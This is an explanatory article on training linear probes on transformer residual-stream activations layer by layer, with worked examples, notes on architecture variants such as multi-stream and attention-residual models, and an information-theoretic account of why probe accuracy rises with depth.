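# Linear probes on the residual stream across transformer layers

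## Transformer blocks, the residual stream and linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the internal activations of a neural network, which are the numbers the network computes between input and output. If the probe can predict some property of the input, such as the language of a sentence, then that property is readable at that point in the network. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the method for image classifiers. Researchers now use it widely on transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer is a stack of similar units, and training one probe per unit shows how readable the property is at each depth.

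### From prompt to prediction

A language model first splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The prompt "Paris is the capital of" has five tokens, one per word, and many models put a special marker in front. Each token has its own vector, called its embedding, in a large table. This vector has 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and 2,560 in Qwen3-4B, a smaller model. Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026) studied both models in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*.

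The vectors then pass through a series of blocks, 32 in the Llama model and 36 in Qwen3-4B. Papers use "block" and "layer" interchangeably. Each block has two parts. The attention part moves information between token positions. For each position, it computes weights for that position and all earlier ones, then uses them to add up vectors derived from those positions. At "of", attention can bring in information from "capital" and "Paris". It can't bring in information from later positions, because decoder models, which write text from left to right, mask them out. The feedforward part then works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer one, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length.

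Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it, and the running total at a position is what Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. One block changes it as follows:

h(l+1) = h(l) + attention output + feedforward output

Here h(l) is the stream at one position after l blocks. The attention output is added to the stream before the feedforward part takes it as input, so the feedforward output depends on h(l) plus the attention output. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show this order in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* by writing the update in two steps. Raimondi and Gabbrielli give a shorter formula, which they label a simplification, where both parts take h(l) as input.

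Both versions also leave out normalization, which rescales a vector to a standard size. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, in which one normalization step comes before the attention part and another before the feedforward part. Each part thus works on a rescaled copy of the stream, while the stream itself stays unscaled.

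After the last block, the model normalizes the stream once more and multiplies it by a final matrix. The result is one number per vocabulary entry, and these numbers become probabilities for the next token. The prediction uses only the vector at the last position. If the model completes the prompt correctly, the vector at "of" gives a high probability to "France".

Some recent models modify the standard residual stream. DeepSeek (2026) built its V4 models with several parallel residual vectors per position, which every block mixes with a learned matrix before adding its own output. Anyone who probes these models must choose one of the vectors, average them or concatenate them. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Moonshot's Kimi K3 has connections that link the residual path across layers, with learned weights for how much each contributes. The single stream is still the standard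 case, and the rest of the discussion assumes it.

### Snapshots, layer numbers and token positions

A snapshot is the residual stream at one token position, recorded after one chosen block. Probes on language models usually take a snapshot as input, and Khatri (2026) calls the stream "the standard probing site" in *Undercurrent*. The Llama model produces 165 snapshots for the five-token prompt, one for each of the five positions at each of 33 depths, counting the embedding as a depth.

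Snapshot 0 is the embedding before any block, snapshot 1 is the output of the first block, and the last snapshot has the same number as the last block. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, which covers a widely used software library, describes the same list, with one output for the embeddings and one for each layer. Other conventions exist, and mixing them up shifts a result by one layer. Odonnat and colleagues number the first block's output 0, so their layer 18 is snapshot 19.

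Khatri found that vLLM, a program for running models at scale, passes along the output of Llama-type blocks in two pieces. The residual stream is their sum, so code that saves only the first piece gets just the feedforward output.

Models differ in their number of layers, so layer 20 can be at a different relative position in each. Relative depth, the layer number divided by the number of layers, makes layers comparable across models. *Represented but misread* (2026), for example, compares models using probes at two thirds of their depth, which is about layer 21 of 32 or layer 24 of 36. Rounding formulas vary slightly. Odonnat and colleagues multiply the percentage by one less than the number of layers and round down, so 0% refers to the output of the first block and the embedding is excluded.

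The experimenter must also choose a token position, and there are three common choices:

- **The last token of the prompt.** In a decoder model only this position can draw on the whole prompt, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) explains, and the model's next word comes from it. Raimondi and Gabbrielli read here for that reason.
- **The token of an entity**, such as "Paris", when the property belongs to a particular thing in the text. If the name has several tokens, researchers often take its last one. In the example prompt "Paris" comes first, so its snapshots hold nothing about the words that follow.
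- **An average over tokens.** Odonnat and colleagues average over all content tokens and leave out special markers and padding. This gives one vector per text, but it blends late positions with early ones that lack most of the context.

Sometimes the task determines which position to probe. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) studies small four-block models that do arithmetic, and probes the residual stream at the "=" sign. By that point, a model must have computed everything it needs for the first token of its answer.

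### The probe and its training

Let h be a snapshot with d numbers, and suppose the property has D possible values. Alain and Bengio's probe is

softmax(Wh + b)

where W is a matrix with D rows and d columns and b is a list of D numbers. The product Wh + b gives one score per value. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by their sum. Raimondi and Gabbrielli, for instance, sorted questions into the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, an educational scale that runs from recalling facts to creating something new. On the Llama model such a probe has 6 × 4,096 weights plus six offsets, or 24,582 trainable numbers. The model has about eight billion.

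When the property has only two values, a single weight vector w is enough. The score is w·h + b, the weighted sum of the snapshot's numbers plus an offset, and a positive score means "yes". The probe divides the space of snapshots in two with a flat boundary, and w, called the probe direction, is perpendicular to that boundary.

To train a probe, the researcher runs the frozen model on labelled prompts, stores the snapshots from one layer, and fits W and b to predict the labels from those snapshots. Each layer gets its own probe, trained from scratch on that layer's snapshots. The researcher fits the probe's weights on the training data, chooses settings using the validation data, and uses the test data only for the final score.

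This separation is essential because each snapshot contains so many numbers. In a space of d dimensions, a flat boundary can split d + 1 points in any way, except in special arrangements such as three points on a line. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a case with 8,192 numbers per snapshot and 100 examples. A probe fits that training data perfectly whether or not the snapshots contain any signal, so only its score on new examples is informative.

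With so few examples, a fixed test set would be tiny, so researchers use cross-validation. They divide the data into several parts, hold out each part in turn, and train on the rest. Raimondi and Gabbrielli used six parts, testing each of their 1,128 questions exactly once. *From Behavior to Mechanism* uses a second round of cross-validation within each training set to choose the settings. Related examples should also stay on the same side of the split between training and test data. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) splits the data by event, so the probe is never tested on a text about an event covered in its training data.

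Three ways of fitting a linear probe recur in the literature.

*Logistic regression* is the most common method for categories. It chooses the weights that give the correct labels the highest probability, usually with a penalty on large weights to limit overfitting. With several categories, it uses the softmax formula above. The fitting problem is convex, so the procedure can't get stuck at a false optimum. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) follows a typical recipe. It rescales every coordinate using its mean and spread in the training data, fits a penalized logistic regression with settings fixed in advance, and reports accuracy on held-out problems. The study needed 7,744 separate classifiers for two versions of a model, which was feasible because each classifier is so small.

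*Ridge regression* is for numerical properties, such as a year or a distance. It picks the w and b that minimize the sum of squared errors plus a penalty proportional to the squared length of w.

The *difference of class means* needs hardly any fitting. The researcher finds the probe direction by subtracting the average of the "no" snapshots from the average of the "yes" snapshots. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) sets the threshold halfway between the two classes' average scores. The method doesn't account for how the snapshots scatter around their averages, which can reduce accuracy when some coordinates vary together. The paper therefore corrects the direction for this scatter when it measures accuracy, and uses the plain difference for its other analyses.

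### Scores and a worked example

Three measures cover most of the results:

- **Accuracy** is the share of examples that the probe labels correctly. It needs a baseline: guessing gives 50% with two equally common categories and 16.7% with Raimondi and Gabbrielli's six.
- **AUROC** is the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1, wherever the threshold lies.
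- **R-squared**, for numerical properties, is the share of the variation that the probe predicts. It is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a probe no better than the average, and it can fall below 0 on new data.

A property is linearly readable at a layer if a linear probe on that layer's activations predicts it better than a stated baseline on held-out data. Many papers call such a property "linearly decodable".

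An invented example with two numbers per snapshot shows the whole procedure. The property being probed is whether a city is a national capital. Each of the four prompts ends in a city's name, and the probe is the difference of class means.

| City | Capital? | Snapshot at layer 1 | Score at layer 1 | Snapshot at layer 2 | Score at layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | yes | (3, 0) | 3 | (3, 3) | 12 |
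| Rome | yes | (−1, 0) | −1 | (−1, 3) | 8 |
| Lyon | no | (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) | 3 |
| Milan | no | (0, −1) | 0 | (0, −1) | −3 |

At layer 1 the capitals average (1, 0) and the other cities average (0, 0), so the probe direction is (1, 0) and the score is the first coordinate. The average scores are 1 and 0, so the threshold is 0.5 and the separating line is the vertical line x = 0.5. Paris, Lyon and Milan fall on the correct side, but Rome does not. No other straight line classifies all four cities correctly, because the segment from Paris to Rome crosses the segment from Lyon to Milan.

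The second block then adds 3 to the second coordinate of both capitals and leaves the other cities unchanged. A feedforward part can do this because its nonlinear function can respond to a first coordinate that is far from zero in either direction. The capitals now average (1, 3) and the others (0, 0). The new direction is (1, 3), the average scores are 10 and 0, and the threshold is 5. All four cities fall on the correct side of the separating line x + 3y = 5.

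Plotting the score against the layer gives the depth profile of the property. Accuracy is 0.75 at layer 1 and 1.00 at layer 2, while AUROC rises from 0.5 to 1. At layer 1, Paris scores higher than both cities in the other class, but Rome scores higher than neither, so only two of the four pairs are in the right order. AUROC is the better guide here because a line in the plane can split three points in any way unless they lie in a row, so a probe can classify three of the four cities correctly whatever their labels. Even the perfect score at layer 2 comes from the same four cities used to fit the line, and a real experiment would have to test it on others.

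## Why probes read the residual stream after each block

A researcher could train a probe on almost any vector inside a transformer, such as the attention output or the hidden layer of the feedforward part, but most choose the residual stream at the end of a block. They usually justify this choice by noting that the stream is the only route from earlier blocks to later ones, that it has the same width at every depth, and that the model turns it into a prediction with a linear map. These facts hold for standard models, but they support weaker conclusions than people often draw from them.

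### The only route between blocks

Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a "communication channel" that does no processing of its own and through which all layers communicate. Block 20 has no direct connection to block 5, so whatever block 5 computed can reach block 20 only as part of the running total. The snapshots at all positions after block l therefore determine everything the remaining blocks will compute for that text. Someone who saved only those vectors could discard the embeddings and the first l blocks and still get the same prediction.

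This holds for a single pass over a fixed text. When the model generates another token, it processes that token starting at the first block, and the early blocks also attend to the prompt's earlier snapshots.

The argument also needs the snapshots at every position, while a probe usually gets one. Attention can bring in the rest later. Leaving out normalization, Elhage and colleagues write the output of one attention head, one of several that work in parallel in each attention part, as

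output at position i = sum over j of A(i,j) · W_O W_V x(j)

Here x(j) is the stream at position j, and A(i,j) is the attention weight from position i to position j. The matrix W_V maps x(j) to a shorter vector, often of 64 or 128 numbers, and W_O maps that vector back to full width. The weights A determine which positions the head reads from, and the two matrices determine what it copies. Information about a property can therefore stay at one token for many blocks before any head copies it to the end of the prompt.

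*MicroLens* (2026) observes such a transfer directly and calls it a "handoff". Geva and colleagues had earlier found that attention moves a subject's attributes to the last token at specific layers. In "Paris is the capital of", the country might be readable at "Paris" after block 10 but at "of" only after block 20. Both curves would be correct, but the onset layer at "of" would mark when the information arrived there, ten blocks after the model computed it. A low score at one position is therefore not evidence that the model lacks the information.

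A snapshot can also lack something that an earlier block computed at the same position. Information stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, so a depth profile can fall as well as rise. Elhage and colleagues found hints of removal in some neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions. These neurons may cancel what they detect. The stream is also crowded. A feedforward part typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-block model, the earlier blocks contain 100 neurons for each dimension of the stream.

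### The same width and a running sum

The residual stream has the same width after every block, so a probe for a given property has the same number of weights at every layer. No layer's probe scores higher just because it has more weights.

The layers also share a set of coordinates, because each block adds to the vector it receives. If u(k) is everything that block k adds, then for any fixed probe direction w

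w·h(l) = w·h(0) + w·u(1) + … + w·u(l)

A linear probe's score on the residual stream splits exactly into contributions from the embedding and from each block. In the invented example with four cities, Paris scores 12 at layer 2 on the probe direction (1, 3). Its layer 1 snapshot (3, 0) contributes 3, and the second block's update (0, 3) contributes 9. The split works only if the probe uses the same direction at every layer. A layer sweep fits a new direction at each layer, and the best direction for a property may change with depth.

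Elhage and colleagues say that the stream has a "deeply linear structure". They infer that it has no privileged basis, meaning that rotating the stream, together with every matrix that connects to it, leaves the model's behavior unchanged. A single coordinate therefore may not mean anything, which is a reason to fit a weighted sum of all of them. A probe fitted with a penalty on the length of w gives the same scores after such a rotation. Rescaling each coordinate by its own spread, a common step before fitting, breaks this symmetry.

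In a short note, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, John Hewitt disputes the larger claim and asks what the stream is supposed to be linear in. He accepts that a snapshot is the sum of all earlier outputs, each with weight one, but these outputs depend on each other. If a researcher adds a vector v to the stream after block q, every later part receives a different input and produces a different output. A later snapshot therefore doesn't change by v or by some simple function of v, as it would if the linearity were useful. Most of this effect comes from normalization and the nonlinear function in the feedforward part, and attention adds to it by changing what it takes from other positions.

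In the four-city example, Milan's snapshot at layer 1 is (0, −1), and the second block adds nothing to it. If we add v = (3, 0) before the second block, the first coordinate is far from zero, so the block adds 3 to the second coordinate. Milan ends at (3, 2) with a score of 9, and the probe classifies it as a capital. If the block had still added nothing, Milan would have ended at (3, −1) with a score of 0, below the threshold of 5.

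Hewitt also points out that a network without residual connections is "linear" in the same sense, since its latest activations are a weighted sum of all earlier outputs, with weight one for the most recent and zero for the rest. By that standard, every neural network is deeply linear. This is a fair objection to inferring behavior from the sum alone, but the weights still matter for probing. When they are all one, an old contribution stays in the vector unless something cancels it, whereas a contribution with weight zero survives only if the latest layer reproduces it.

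Elhage and colleagues also say that each part makes a linear "read" from the stream and a linear "write" back to it. Hewitt rejects both descriptions. He argues against the linear read that beginning with a matrix multiplication does not make a feedforward part any more linear. He argues against the linear write that normalization follows the second matrix, but this is true only of some designs. In the usual design, normalization comes before the part, and the feedforward output is exactly a weighted sum of the second matrix's columns, with the neurons' activations as weights. His main point still holds, because those activations depend nonlinearly on the stream.

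He concedes that the model's predictions are log-linear in the last layer and that additive changes to the stream often carry forward well in practice. He suggests that residual connections may make functions that rely on additive flow easier to learn. He asks researchers to judge a method by its results and to stop citing the architecture as a reason to trust it.

A linear probe's score on held-out data is an empirical result, and it doesn't require a linear relation between one layer and the next. Applying a direction from layer 10 to layer 20 does require one, as does predicting how an edit at layer 10 will affect later layers.

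Training makes the layers more linear in a separate sense, by straightening the path of a token's snapshots. In *Transformer Alignment in Large Language Models*, Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024) measured this in 38 open models. They rescaled every step between consecutive snapshots to length one, then divided the number of steps by the distance between the ends of the rescaled path. A straight path gives 1. The models averaged 4.25 after training and 6.54 with random initial weights. In a 32-block model, a score of 4.25 means that 32 unit steps end about 7.5 units from the start, so even the trained path is far from straight.

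### A linear map at the end

After the last block, the score of a vocabulary token t is u(t) · norm(h(L)), where u(t) is that token's row in the final matrix, h(L) is the last snapshot and norm is the final normalization. To compare "France" with "Germany", take the difference between the two scores:

(u(France) − u(Germany)) · norm(h(L))

The difference between the two tokens' logits is the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities, which is what log-linear means here. The difference between their rows in the unembedding matrix works like a probe direction, with a flat boundary between the snapshots that favor one token and those that favor the other. So a linear probe on the last snapshot applies the same kind of test as the model's own output.

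The resemblance ends at the last layer. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) writes the final scores in terms of an intermediate snapshot:

scores = W_U · norm(h(l) + all later updates)

The snapshot h(l) does not include the later updates, which depend on it nonlinearly. The logit lens turns any snapshot into a prediction over output tokens by skipping these updates and applying the final normalization and the final matrix, W_U, straight to h(l). The paper deliberately uses this method to measure how close the stream already is to a state from which the answer can be read directly. According to Hewitt, nothing in the architecture makes such a readout a valid picture of what the model is about to output.

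Other lenses are designed to account for the missing blocks. The tuned lens fits a matrix and an offset for each layer, so that the corrected snapshot predicts the model's final output. According to *What do your logits know?* (2026), the tuned lens's predictions at intermediate layers are better calibrated than the logit lens's. *MicroLens* describes another version, which uses the average effect that a small change at one layer has on the top of the network, estimated once on web text. The tuned lens's better calibration suggests that middle snapshots are not yet in the output's format, since otherwise a fitted correction would improve little.

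For middle layers, the case for a linear probe depends on what the next blocks do. Each neuron in a feedforward part starts from a weighted sum of the normalized stream, so a single neuron can detect a linearly readable property. A whole feedforward part can also detect properties that are not linearly readable. In the invented example, the second block separates the capitals from the other cities, which no linear probe can do at layer 1. A failed linear probe therefore does not show that the model can't use the property.

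### Reading points inside a block

A probe can read vectors from several places in a block, including its end. Odonnat and colleagues recorded vectors at eight places in each block. The table lists the main ones, along with the block's whole update, and shows for each whether the vectors at all token positions would be enough to compute the rest of the forward pass.

| Reading point | What the vector holds | Enough to finish the run? |
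|---|---|---|
| Normalized input to a part | The stream at a standard size | No, its original length is missing |
| Attention output alone | What attention adds | No |
| Stream after attention | The previous snapshot plus the attention output | Yes |
| Hidden feedforward activations | One number per neuron, usually a longer vector | No |
| Feedforward output alone | What the feedforward part adds | No |
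| Stream after the feedforward part | The snapshot | Yes |
| Block update alone | Attention output plus feedforward output | No |

Only the two readings of the residual stream itself, one after attention and one after the feedforward part, contain everything that later blocks depend on. Taking both doubles the number of probes, from 32 to 64 on the Llama model, but shows at which of the two points a property becomes readable. Researchers who take only one usually choose the reading after the feedforward part, because it falls on the boundary between blocks and matches the list of outputs that common software returns.

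The residual stream after each block is convenient to probe, but it is not necessarily the best place to find a property. In most of Odonnat and colleagues' language-model evaluations, a probe on the normalized feedforward input at 60% of the model's depth beat one on the residual stream after the last block. The normalized input is worth probing because it is the vector the feedforward part receives. However, the unnormalized stream bypasses that part and keeps its original length.

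A block's update contains only what that block adds to the residual stream, not everything accumulated in the snapshot. In the invented example, the second block adds (0, 3) to both capitals and nothing to Lyon or Milan, so its update alone identifies the capitals perfectly. But a probe on that update can't distinguish Lyon from Milan, because the update is zero for both. A probe on the snapshot can, because their second coordinates are 1 and −1. Since an update isolates one block's contribution, probes on updates are useful for investigating which block computes a property.

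### The stream gets longer with depth

The length of a snapshot, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, usually grows from block to block. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 blocks, it grows by about 4.5% per block over most of the depth, so the vector is almost five times as long at block 41 as at block 5. In a few models the length shrinks over some layers, and at the marker that starts the prompt it often changes differently than at other tokens.

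Aubry and colleagues measured the lengths of the steps between snapshots. On 1,200 benchmark prompts, the estimated growth rate of these lengths varied little across layers in most of the trained models, as expected if the growth is exponential. With random initial weights, the steps had nearly equal lengths, so the growth comes from training and not from the architecture alone.

Normalization is a plausible explanation for this growth. Each part receives a copy of the stream rescaled to a standard size, without the stream's true length, so it would be hard for that part to write a vector that exactly cancels an old one. Adding a longer new vector is easier and makes the old one matter less. *Attention Residuals* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the growth as a defect, arguing that it progressively dilutes each layer's contribution.

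Growth in the snapshots' length first causes a problem with the probe's penalty on squared weights. If all the snapshots at a layer become five times as long, weights one fifth as large give the same outputs, and the penalty falls to one twenty-fifth. A penalty setting that restrains the probe at layer 5 may barely restrain it at layer 41, so part of the difference between the scores at the two layers could come from the fitting procedure. Researchers can avoid this by rescaling the snapshots at each layer, or by choosing the penalty separately for each layer on validation data.

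Lengths also vary between snapshots at the same layer. A common form of normalization divides a vector by the square root of the average of its squared coordinates, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. It gives (3, 4) and (6, 8) the same result, but a probe on the raw stream treats them differently. In the invented example, Lyon's layer 2 snapshot (0, 1) scores 3, below the threshold of 5. Doubling it to (0, 2) raises the score to 6, so the probe labels Lyon a capital. A part of the model that reads the normalized vector would receive the same input in both cases.

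A probe fitted to raw residual vectors can use their length, which the next block does not receive directly. Length still affects later computation, because a given update changes the direction of a short vector more than that of a long one. Normalizing the vectors before fitting brings the probe closer to what the next block can use, while leaving them raw keeps the full state. Either choice is defensible if every layer is treated the same way. The last layer needs checking because some definitions include the final normalization in its output. Aubry and colleagues include it in their equations, so their last vector is normalized, unlike the others.

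### Models with several streams

The parallel residual vectors in DeepSeek's V4 models come from a design called hyper-connections. DeepSeek gives the update as

X(l+1) = B X(l) + C F(A X(l))

X(l) holds the parallel vectors, one per row, and F is an attention or feedforward sublayer. A combines the rows into one vector of ordinary width as input to F. C distributes F's output over the rows, and B mixes the old rows. The model computes part of A, B and C from the current input, so they differ from token to token.

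Free mixing disturbs the path that lets a residual stream pass through a block unchanged. DeepSeek's *mHC* (2025) reports that this causes severe training instability. The remedy is to restrict B to matrices with no negative entries whose rows and columns each sum to one. *Motif 3* (2026) has four streams of this kind and rescales what each part adds to prevent extreme activations at large depth. Raschka lists a four-stream path in GLM-5.3-Flash as well.

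"After each block" now refers to four vectors, which can be combined into a probe's input in several ways. One reason to average them is that each column of B sums to one, so mixing leaves their total unchanged, apart from small numerical errors. As in an ordinary stream, the total changes only when a part adds its output. But averaging discards the differences between the four vectors, and they differ a good deal. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 512 passages of web text through DeepSeek-V4-Flash for *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* The streams start out identical, but from layer 1 on, the average cosine similarity between them is about 0.40, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

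Probing a single stream is riskier. V4-Flash has 43 layers with two parts each, and a typical part effectively uses about two of the four streams. The streams used change with depth. Streams 0 and 1 are the main inputs for 32 of the 44 parts in the first half, and streams 2 and 3 are the main inputs for 36 of the 42 in the second. A probe on stream 0 alone could stop detecting a property halfway through the layers because the model has started storing it in another stream.

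The combined input A X(l) has ordinary width and is exactly what the next part receives, but it can leave out content that another stream carries for a later block. Concatenating all four streams keeps all of that content. In V4-Flash, this gives 16,384 numbers per position and four times as many probe weights, which increases the risk of overfitting.

Zhao and colleagues also found that the streams exchange information mainly in the first half. Removing the mixing from layers 0 to 21 raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 41%, compared with only 1.9% for layers 22 to 42. A researcher therefore has better grounds for tracking one stream from layer to layer in the second half.

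Streams with similar representations aren't interchangeable either. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained a four-stream model with 781 million parameters, set two streams to zero at a time, and then restored one of them. When they zeroed streams 1 and 3, which had fairly similar representations, restoring stream 3 undid 82% of the change in the model's predictions on average, while restoring stream 1 undid 67%. They note that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and don't apply directly to models with several.

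### Models that choose among earlier outputs

Attention residuals replace the running total of earlier outputs with a weighted average. In Chen and colleagues' method, each layer takes its own average, with weights that depend on the input and sum to one. Kimi (2026) names the method as one of two main architectural updates in K3, its open model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

Storing every earlier output takes a lot of memory, so K3 divides its 93 layers into eight groups, as Su (2026) describes in *Low-Rank Attention Residuals*. The model adds up the outputs within each group, stores the sum at the end of the group, and starts a new sum from zero. Each part can read the embedding, the stored sums and the current partial sum, which come to at most nine vectors. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model that uses the same scheme with groups of four transformer blocks.

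In such a model, the partial sum is a poor choice for a depth profile, even though it is the vector that looks most like a residual stream. Suppose a block in the second group makes a property readable. When the third group begins, the partial sum is empty and a probe on it falls to its baseline, although every later part of the model can still get the property from the stored sum of the second group. The curve would drop at each group boundary only because the partial sum resets there.

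The weighted average that the next part receives avoids these resets. However, each part has its own weights, so the curve can change between layers even when the available information stays the same. The full equivalent of a snapshot is the whole set of available vectors, which in K3, with 7,168 numbers per vector, is up to 64,512 numbers per token position. A researcher could also add up all the outputs to rebuild an ordinary stream, but no part of the model receives that sum. Even the final prediction comes from a separate weighted average, which the model computes just before its output matrix.

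## Information that is present and information a linear probe can read

Probe scores often rise with depth, even though each layer's only input is the output of the layer before it. This is possible because the residual stream at a given layer can contain more information about a property than a linear probe can extract, and later layers can make more of that information linearly readable.

### The data processing inequality

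The mutual information I(X;Y) is the number of bits by which learning X reduces the uncertainty about Y. It is zero when X and Y are independent. Let Y be the property and H(l) the snapshots at all token positions after block l. Block l+1 computes H(l+1) from H(l) alone, so the data processing inequality applies:

I(H(l+1); Y) ≤ I(H(l); Y)

No block can add information about the property, however much computation it does.

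A photograph of the savannah contains at most one bit about whether there is a lion in it, and no layer of a classifier can contain more information about the lion than the layer before. Alain and Bengio developed their probes while thinking about why the layers are useful even so. Their answer is that the layers make information convenient to use, which mutual information doesn't measure. They compare a picture of a lion with a hex dump of the image, its raw bytes printed as digits and letters. The hex dump contains no less information, but nobody could quickly find the lion in it.

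Alain and Bengio's main example is ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes and has 16 residual additions. A probe on the input had an error rate of 0.99. The error was 0.94 after the first addition and 0.31 after the last, and it rose only once in between, from 0.76 to 0.77. Part of this fall occurs because later probes receive more numbers. Alain and Bengio pooled each channel into a single number, which leaves three numbers at the input, 256 after the first addition and 2,048 after the last. But the error also fell from 0.77 to 0.51 over six additions that all have 1,024 channels, and the probes' size can't explain that drop.

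Linear probes can become more accurate across layers even when the network is untrained. In a small network for classifying handwritten digits, with random initial weights, the probe error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers. Most of the drop came at the first ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

### The XOR example

A two-bit example shows how this happens. Suppose a snapshot has three coordinates. The first holds a bit a and the second a bit b, each written as +1 or −1, and the third is empty. The label is whether the bits differ (XOR), and all four combinations of a and b are equally common.

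| a | b | Do they differ? | Snapshot before the block | Snapshot after the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 2) |
| −1 | −1 | no | (−1, −1, 0) | (−1, −1, 2) |
| 1 | −1 | yes | (1, −1, 0) | (1, −1, 0) |
| −1 | 1 | yes | (−1, 1, 0) | (−1, 1, 0) |

A logistic probe trained on the snapshots before the block learns weights of zero. Each case has an opposite with the same label, such as (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so any weights that raise the score of one lower the score of the other by the same amount. The worse score adds more to the logistic loss than the better score removes, so the loss is lowest when every case gets a probability of one half. The hand-picked rule "they differ if a + b is less than 1" does somewhat better. It fails only on (−1, −1), and three of the four cases is the most that any straight line can get right.

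The feedforward part of the next block needs two neurons to fix this. One computes ReLU(a + b) and the other ReLU(−a − b). Their sum is |a + b|, which is 2 when the bits agree and 0 when they differ. The block writes this sum to the third coordinate, where a probe with its boundary at 1 can classify every case correctly.

The mutual information between the snapshot and the label is one bit before and after the block, because a and b determine the label from the start. The block only writes the label in a form that a linear probe can read.

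A single ReLU neuron with random weights would almost always be enough. Unless one of its two weights is exactly zero, its output moves the four points out of a common plane, so a flat boundary can split them in any way. This plausibly explains why the first ReLU of the untrained digit network helped so much.

### Reformatting at one position and importing from others

The inequality above applies to the snapshots at all positions together, but a probe on a transformer usually reads the snapshot at only one position. Its score there can rise for two reasons.

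The feedforward part computes what it adds at "of" using only the stream already at "of". By the data processing inequality, it can reformat the information at that position, as in the XOR example, but can't increase it.

Attention also draws on earlier positions, so the inequality doesn't limit how much information "of" can gain from it. The information at one position can increase while the total over all positions stays the same or falls. Probing the stream both after attention and after the feedforward part can partly separate gains in information from reformatting. If probe accuracy rises across the feedforward part, the cause can only be reformatting, but a rise across the attention part can have either cause.

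*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda et al., 2020) gives an example of a word whose own embedding isn't enough to determine its part of speech. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, and only the rest of the sentence shows which. In "greed can blind love", the word comes last, so attention can draw on the words before it. In "love is blind", it comes first. BERT can still use the words that follow because it reads in both directions, but a decoder model can't at any layer.

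*Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* (2026) shows this limit with Greek sentences whose type depends on words in a relative clause. Probes for the sentence type perform at chance at every layer until those words appear, after which the probes beat chance from the early layers onward.

In other cases the information arrives late or incompletely. *How Much is Left?* (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-4B to predict how many tokens remained in its answer to a math problem. A probe on the embedding, which reflects only the current token, did poorly. The error decreased mostly across the middle third of the network and leveled off at around 80 tokens. Attention must have supplied the missing context, although later computation may also have made the information easier for a linear probe to read. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) probed for the number of times a letter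 occurs in a word. Accuracy at the word's last token was above 80% in most layers, but it was always below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that two different prompts almost surely give a decoder model different vectors at the last token, which complicates the idea of importing information. The proof assumes random initial weights and a finite number of training steps. The paper also compares about five billion pairs of prompts and finds no identical vectors at any layer of the models tested.

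This means that, in principle, the last position already identifies the whole prompt after the first block. Later attention brings information to that position in a larger and more accessible form. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair of prompts was only 0.001 apart after the first layer, compared with 0.129 halfway up and 0.620 at the end, though some of that increase reflects the growing length of the residual stream vectors. A difference of 0.001 spread over 4,096 numbers is enough to distinguish two prompts in principle, but an ordinary probe could hardly use it.

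### Usable information

Mutual information can't express this difference, since it places no limit on the computation needed to extract an answer. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define an alternative that depends on a chosen family of predictors, V. For a linear probe, V contains every linear map followed by a softmax. A predictor f takes a snapshot x and gives a probability f[x](y) to each possible value y of the property. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average loss that the family can reach or approach:

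H_V(Y|X) = lowest average of −log f[x](y) over all f in V

Let H_V(Y) be the same quantity for predictors that receive no snapshot. The usable information, or V-information, is the improvement that the snapshot makes possible:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

The family must include predictors that ignore the snapshot, so the result is never negative. It is zero when X and Y are independent, which fits the chance-level scores on the unfinished Greek sentences.

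In the XOR example with logarithms to base 2, H_V(Y) is one bit. Before the block, the best logistic probe gives every case a probability of one half, so its loss is also one bit and the usable information is zero. After the block, the loss approaches zero as the probe's weights grow, and the usable information is one bit. The mutual information is one bit both before and after the block.

Usable information equals mutual information if V contains every possible predictor, and it is proportional to R-squared if V consists of linear regressions with a fixed amount of Gaussian noise.

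Xu and colleagues illustrate the idea with encrypted messages. An encrypted text has the same mutual information with its topic as the original, because unlimited computation could decrypt it. But decryption makes the topic far easier for any realistic reader to predict. They describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) disagrees, since processing only makes existing information more usable. This second description is better because the inequality is about mutual information, so a gain in usable information doesn't violate it.

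Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information, which is hard to measure between vectors with thousands of continuous coordinates. For a family of predictors with limited complexity, Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error that typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so quadrupling the examples halves the bound.

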